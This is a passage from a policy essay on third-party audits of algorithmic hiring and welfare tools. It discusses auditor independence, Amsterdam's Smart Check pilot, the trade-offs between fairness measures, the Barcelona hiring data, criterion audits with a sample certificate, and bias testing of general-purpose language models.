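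NetChoice, a technology trade association, draws the opposite conclusion in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argues that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million even though there are no auditors to hire and no standards for them to apply. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit is modest. The auditor only has to verify that the developer followed its own published plan, not that the model is safe.

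NYU Stern has the better argument on feasibility, since accountants routinely check whether companies follow written procedures. But such an audit has limited value, because a developer that promises little has little to violate. NYU Stern itself complains of plans that say a company "may" consult outside experts, and nobody can audit such a promise.

### What auditors need to know

A thorough audit of a hiring tool requires expertise in statistics, security and law. Auditors have to calculate a margin of error and know when 13 comparisons will produce a false alarm. They also have to test whether hidden text in a CV changes its score, and know when an employer can legally justify unequal selection rates. Few people can do all of this, so a competent audit usually needs a team. New York's rules on independence don't require auditors to have any of this expertise.

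Algorithm auditors also lack shared standards, like those accountants have, for how much evidence to collect and how to word a conclusion. Lam and colleagues, who write from the auditors' side, admit that the lack of agreed methods makes the quality of audits inconsistent. They add that auditors may be liable for false assurance and have no way to show that they followed accepted practice. They propose a common framework for compliance audits.

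Business groups cite a shortage of auditors as a reason to delay mandatory audits. In a letter the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations call the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and ask for certified professionals who face legal consequences for negligence. BSA, a software industry group, argues that legislators should first establish where outside verification is necessary.

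The committee had replied to a similar objection in 2025 by naming auditing firms that grew out of New York's law, including Holistic AI and BABL AI, and bodies that certify individuals, such as the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involves or directly relates to algorithm audits. Auditors exist, but anyone can enter the field, and experience with impact ratios doesn't qualify a firm to examine an AI developer's defences against model theft.

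### Which remedies change what auditors report

| Remedy | Intended effect | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on other business | The auditor has no side contract to lose | EU Digital Services Act, 12 months before and after the audit | The auditor still wants next year's audit |
| Rotation | A newcomer looks at the system afresh | Digital Services Act, after 10 years; China, after three audits in a row | The company picks the successor |
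| Pay not tied to the result | The auditor earns no bonus for a pass | Digital Services Act; Illinois from 2028 | The company can drop a strict auditor |
| Accreditation | Someone checks competence in advance | Europe's notified bodies | Too few may qualify |
| Public register | Clients and the public can look up auditors and report them | California from 2029 | Weak auditors can register too |
| Assignment by a regulator | The auditee can't reward leniency with more work | China's expert re-reviews of AI ethics | The regulator needs money and expertise |
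| Liability | Careless work becomes expensive | Lawsuits against financial auditors | Rejected applicants rarely learn of a bad audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a dishonest audit | AB 1405 | It covers the auditor's staff, not the auditee's |

*Outsider Oversight* criticises AI policy for neglecting the lessons of other fields, and the most useful evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran there with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% actually did.

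For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams remeasured some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The auditors also measured something physical against a fixed limit, which makes a false report easier to catch than a convenient choice of comparison group in an algorithm audit.

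The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002) that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. This is a reason not to expect too much from bans on selling such services. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese companies in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) and found that auditors made more corrections to accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Knowing that a successor will read the files may therefore improve audits, although these partners rotated within the same firm.

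Inspecting auditors also seems to improve their work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect reported more doubts about clients' survival and more weaknesses in clients' internal controls than auditors in countries that barred its inspectors. AB 1405 lets California's agency investigate complaints but doesn't provide for routine inspections.

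Reputation is a less reliable safeguard. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen approved those books despite the risk to its reputation.

Some proposals come closer to the Gujarat design. Anthropic, which would have to undergo such reviews, has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators of advanced models don't depend on any one developer. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, a government centre would license and discipline verification organisations and receive their findings, but developers would still hire the organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

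New York could test the full design on a small scale by assigning auditors to employers at random from an approved list, charging each employer a fixed fee and having a second team repeat some of the calculations. If the share of tools with low impact ratios then rose sharply, that would be good evidence that letting employers choose their auditors had been affecting the results.

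## Can an audit certify that a system is fair?

If New York solved the problem of lenient auditors, and an honest employer gave a competent auditor complete records, could the auditor certify that the employer's hiring tool is fair? Amsterdam came close to these conditions when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias, released its code to journalists and stopped using the model when the results were bad.

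### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to the investigators and catch more errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

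The city first ran the model on about a year of earlier applications, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

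The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among those that hadn't, they did the reverse. The gap in false alarms between the two groups almost disappeared, and accuracy improved by 20% in internal tests.

In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but the official in charge ended the pilot that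 November. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The excess of investigations probably arose because the model's cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

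The gap between men and women may have been partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% less likely to 62% more likely. The city was right not to declare the model fair, but a gap of this size in such a small pilot might not have proved it unfair.

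### Choosing a measure means taking a side

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model in four ways:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
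| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Someone who wants flags to be equally reliable for everyone would choose the fourth. No model that makes mistakes could have equalised all four measures, because the groups differed in how often their applications deserved investigation. For example, if a model wrongly flags the same share of each group, blameless applicants face a higher risk of being flagged in the group where they are rarer, so the third measure is unequal. When the city narrowed the gap in false alarms, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined, also grew.

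A needless home visit is a harm, which is a good reason to count needless investigations. But the reason is moral and political, and an auditor has no special authority to make that choice for the people of Amsterdam.

The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, rejected the whole project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate". Equal error rates would not have answered that objection. An auditor can still report a result under a stated measure, as long as they also state who chose the measure and why.

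### Justification and alternatives

A ratio also can't establish whether a tool is lawful. In an American disparate impact case, the applicants must first show that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer can respond that the practice serves a business need, and the applicants must then prove that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative without undue hardship. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that applicants bear this burden although they usually know far less about the model than the employer.

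The impact ratio matters mainly at the first step. Suppose one hiring tool has a ratio of 0.7, and no equally accurate tool has a higher one. Another has a ratio of 0.85, but its maker could raise it to 0.95 without losing accuracy. The second tool passes the four-fifths rule, yet it may be harder to defend in court. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question about any screening device is whether it measures "what the job requires".

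Cen and colleagues propose a way for auditors to estimate how small the gap between groups could be at a given level of accuracy. An auditor trains as few as seven small models, finds the best combinations of accuracy and equality among them, and uses a formula to predict the best combinations for a model as large as the company's. The company has to supply some of its data and say roughly how large its model is. If its model falls far short of the predicted combinations, a better alternative probably exists. The researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data, with one measure of fairness and one of accuracy. A court would still have to decide whether switching to the alternative would cause undue hardship.

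Legal standards can also change while the tool stays the same. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). If judges adopted that view, some tools that are unlawful today would become lawful without any change to their code or ratios.

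### Decisions before and after the tool

The tool is only one step in the hiring process that applicants experience. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, an employer sends in a vacancy and an analyst turns it into search terms. Software called TalentClue returns matching profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer chooses. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

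Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of the women and 11.9% of the men, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, the ratio was 1.03. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

The audit couldn't determine who or what caused these gaps. The agency didn't record its analysts' search terms, TalentClue kept its ranking method secret, and the data didn't include candidates' qualifications. The gaps therefore don't prove that the software was biased, and an audit that found no bias in the software would not have ruled out bias at the agency.

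Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have found the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. That claim goes too far, because a New York auditor would examine the tool's own output instead of comparing registered with hired candidates. Even examining the output would have been difficult in Barcelona, since the agency kept no record of the people the software left out.

Human decisions can also weaken or reverse a tool's bias. In Amsterdam's Smart Check, one employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit, according to the city's own description in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. An auditor could examine all these steps, but the findings would apply only to that organisation. A vendor of hiring software therefore can't buy one audit that covers every customer's hiring.

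### Change after the audit

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although nobody documented a change to the software or a deliberate correction. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself narrows a gap measured in percentage points. If men and women each made up half of the candidates, the impact ratio would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would then have failed the process in 2017 and passed it in 2022, and neither audit would have covered the years in between.

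Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which can test a system before release or in situations that haven't arisen yet. Prospective tests help, but the auditor has to guess which changes will matter. A live trial like Amsterdam's avoids some of that guesswork.

Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing company Eticas.ai, recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. The company could benefit from the extra demand, but the Barcelona figures support the recommendation. Monitoring needs careful statistics too, because an employer that tests an unbiased tool every month at the usual 5% significance level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

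### What a certificate can honestly say

The best defence of certification is that auditors don't need to certify fairness. An accountant who approves a company's accounts for a given year states that they follow certain rules. Investors find that useful, even though the accountant doesn't promise that the business is well run or that its shares are a good investment.

Lam and colleagues apply this idea to algorithms in what they call a criterion audit. An independent auditor determines whether a system meets a published list of criteria, each specific enough to allow a clear answer. The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the company's evidence and verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The public report gives the result for each criterion and an overall opinion. The company normally does the testing, which saves time and keeps auditors from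 having to judge their own tests.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for New York's law. Eight cover the calculation of impact ratios, three require someone at the company to be responsible for the risk of bias, and three concern a risk assessment. The risk assessment can reveal problems that a ratio would miss. For example, software may spread candidates over several pages, and recruiters may mostly contact those on the first. An auditor who knows this can check who appears there.

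These criteria go beyond New York's requirements, but none of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio. A company could apparently meet them by correctly calculating and disclosing a poor result. A more informative statement about a hiring tool might read:

> We examined version 4.2 of the CV scorer that Example Ltd used to select warehouse applicants for interview in Boston from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. We required an impact ratio for women of at least 0.80, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that mark. The tool advanced 2,700 of 6,000 men and 2,484 of 6,000 women. The ratio was 0.92, with an interval from 0.88 to 0.96, so the tool met this requirement. We did not know the sex of another 400 applicants, but no assumption about them would lower the ratio below 0.85. We did not examine race, disability, the interviews or whether the scores predict job performance. This opinion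 lapses after 12 months, or earlier if Example Ltd changes the model, the cut-off or the type of job.

A reader who prefers another measure can see that the auditor didn't use it. The statement doesn't cover whether the tool is lawful, whether the interviews were fair or whether next year's version will get the same result.

It also puts the burden of proof on the company. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies, weak evidence favours the company. Under that presumption, the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would not be found to fail, because the interval for its ratio, 0.59 to 1.09, includes passing values. Under the criterion in the example, it would fail until the company had more data.

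The comparison with accounting has limits. Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a "disclaimer", in which they decline to give one. Lam and colleagues note that algorithm auditors have no widely accepted equivalent. Their criteria also refer to the federal guidelines on employee selection for significance calculations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind those guidelines to the White House for review, so an auditor who relies on them should state which version they used.

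### Information or a shield

Even imperfect audits can inform organisations and change what they do. Tests of Smart Check led Amsterdam to stop the pilot. Rejecting the flawed model didn't make the alternative fair, because the tests also revealed bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which the city has gone back to relying on. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

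Publicity can also pressure companies. Vendors of face analysis software improved their products after an audit named them and published the disparities, as Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*.

But a certificate can also make a system harder to challenge. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's data protection officer and Deloitte had both approved Smart Check. In the Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes that claim and omits the pilot's results. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the many protocols had obscured larger questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all.

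In court, a certificate could widen the gap in resources between a rejected applicant and an employer. The employer could produce a favourable expert report, while the applicant may not have the data to dispute it. This is a strong objection to a badge that just says "certified", but a much weaker one to a published statement that includes the counts, because the applicant's own expert can use them to calculate a different measure.

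### Models with no fixed use

A certificate like the one for the CV scorer depends on a stated use, but people use general-purpose language models for many tasks that no audit law lists. Alexander and colleagues looked for bias in everyday activities, which they took from an American survey of how people spend their time. They had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable choices for each activity. The model then played invented people of different races, gender identities or political views, 20 from each group, and made their choices.

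The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 of them, across all 17 areas of life in the survey. For example, when choosing between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters took the formal option, such as an online portal, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

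The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were searching for it and could rewrite a situation up to three times if they found none. Even with four attempts at every combination, though, chance would have produced only about 150 cases, so it can't explain most of them. A more serious limitation is that the model was playing members of a group, and how it plays them may differ from how it treats them as users or applicants.

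A longer list of uses wouldn't settle which differences matter. When the researchers asked 500 people which cases most deserved review, the size of the gap had little influence on their choices. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic.

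An auditor can still certify one use of a general model, such as scoring warehouse applicants with fixed instructions and a fixed cut-off. Two recruiters who write their own instructions are in effect using different tools, and each tool would need a separate test. If the developer updates the model, every certificate based on the old version lapses. A developer could have many uses tested in advance, but it would have to publish the list, and an employer whose use isn't on it would still need its own audit.
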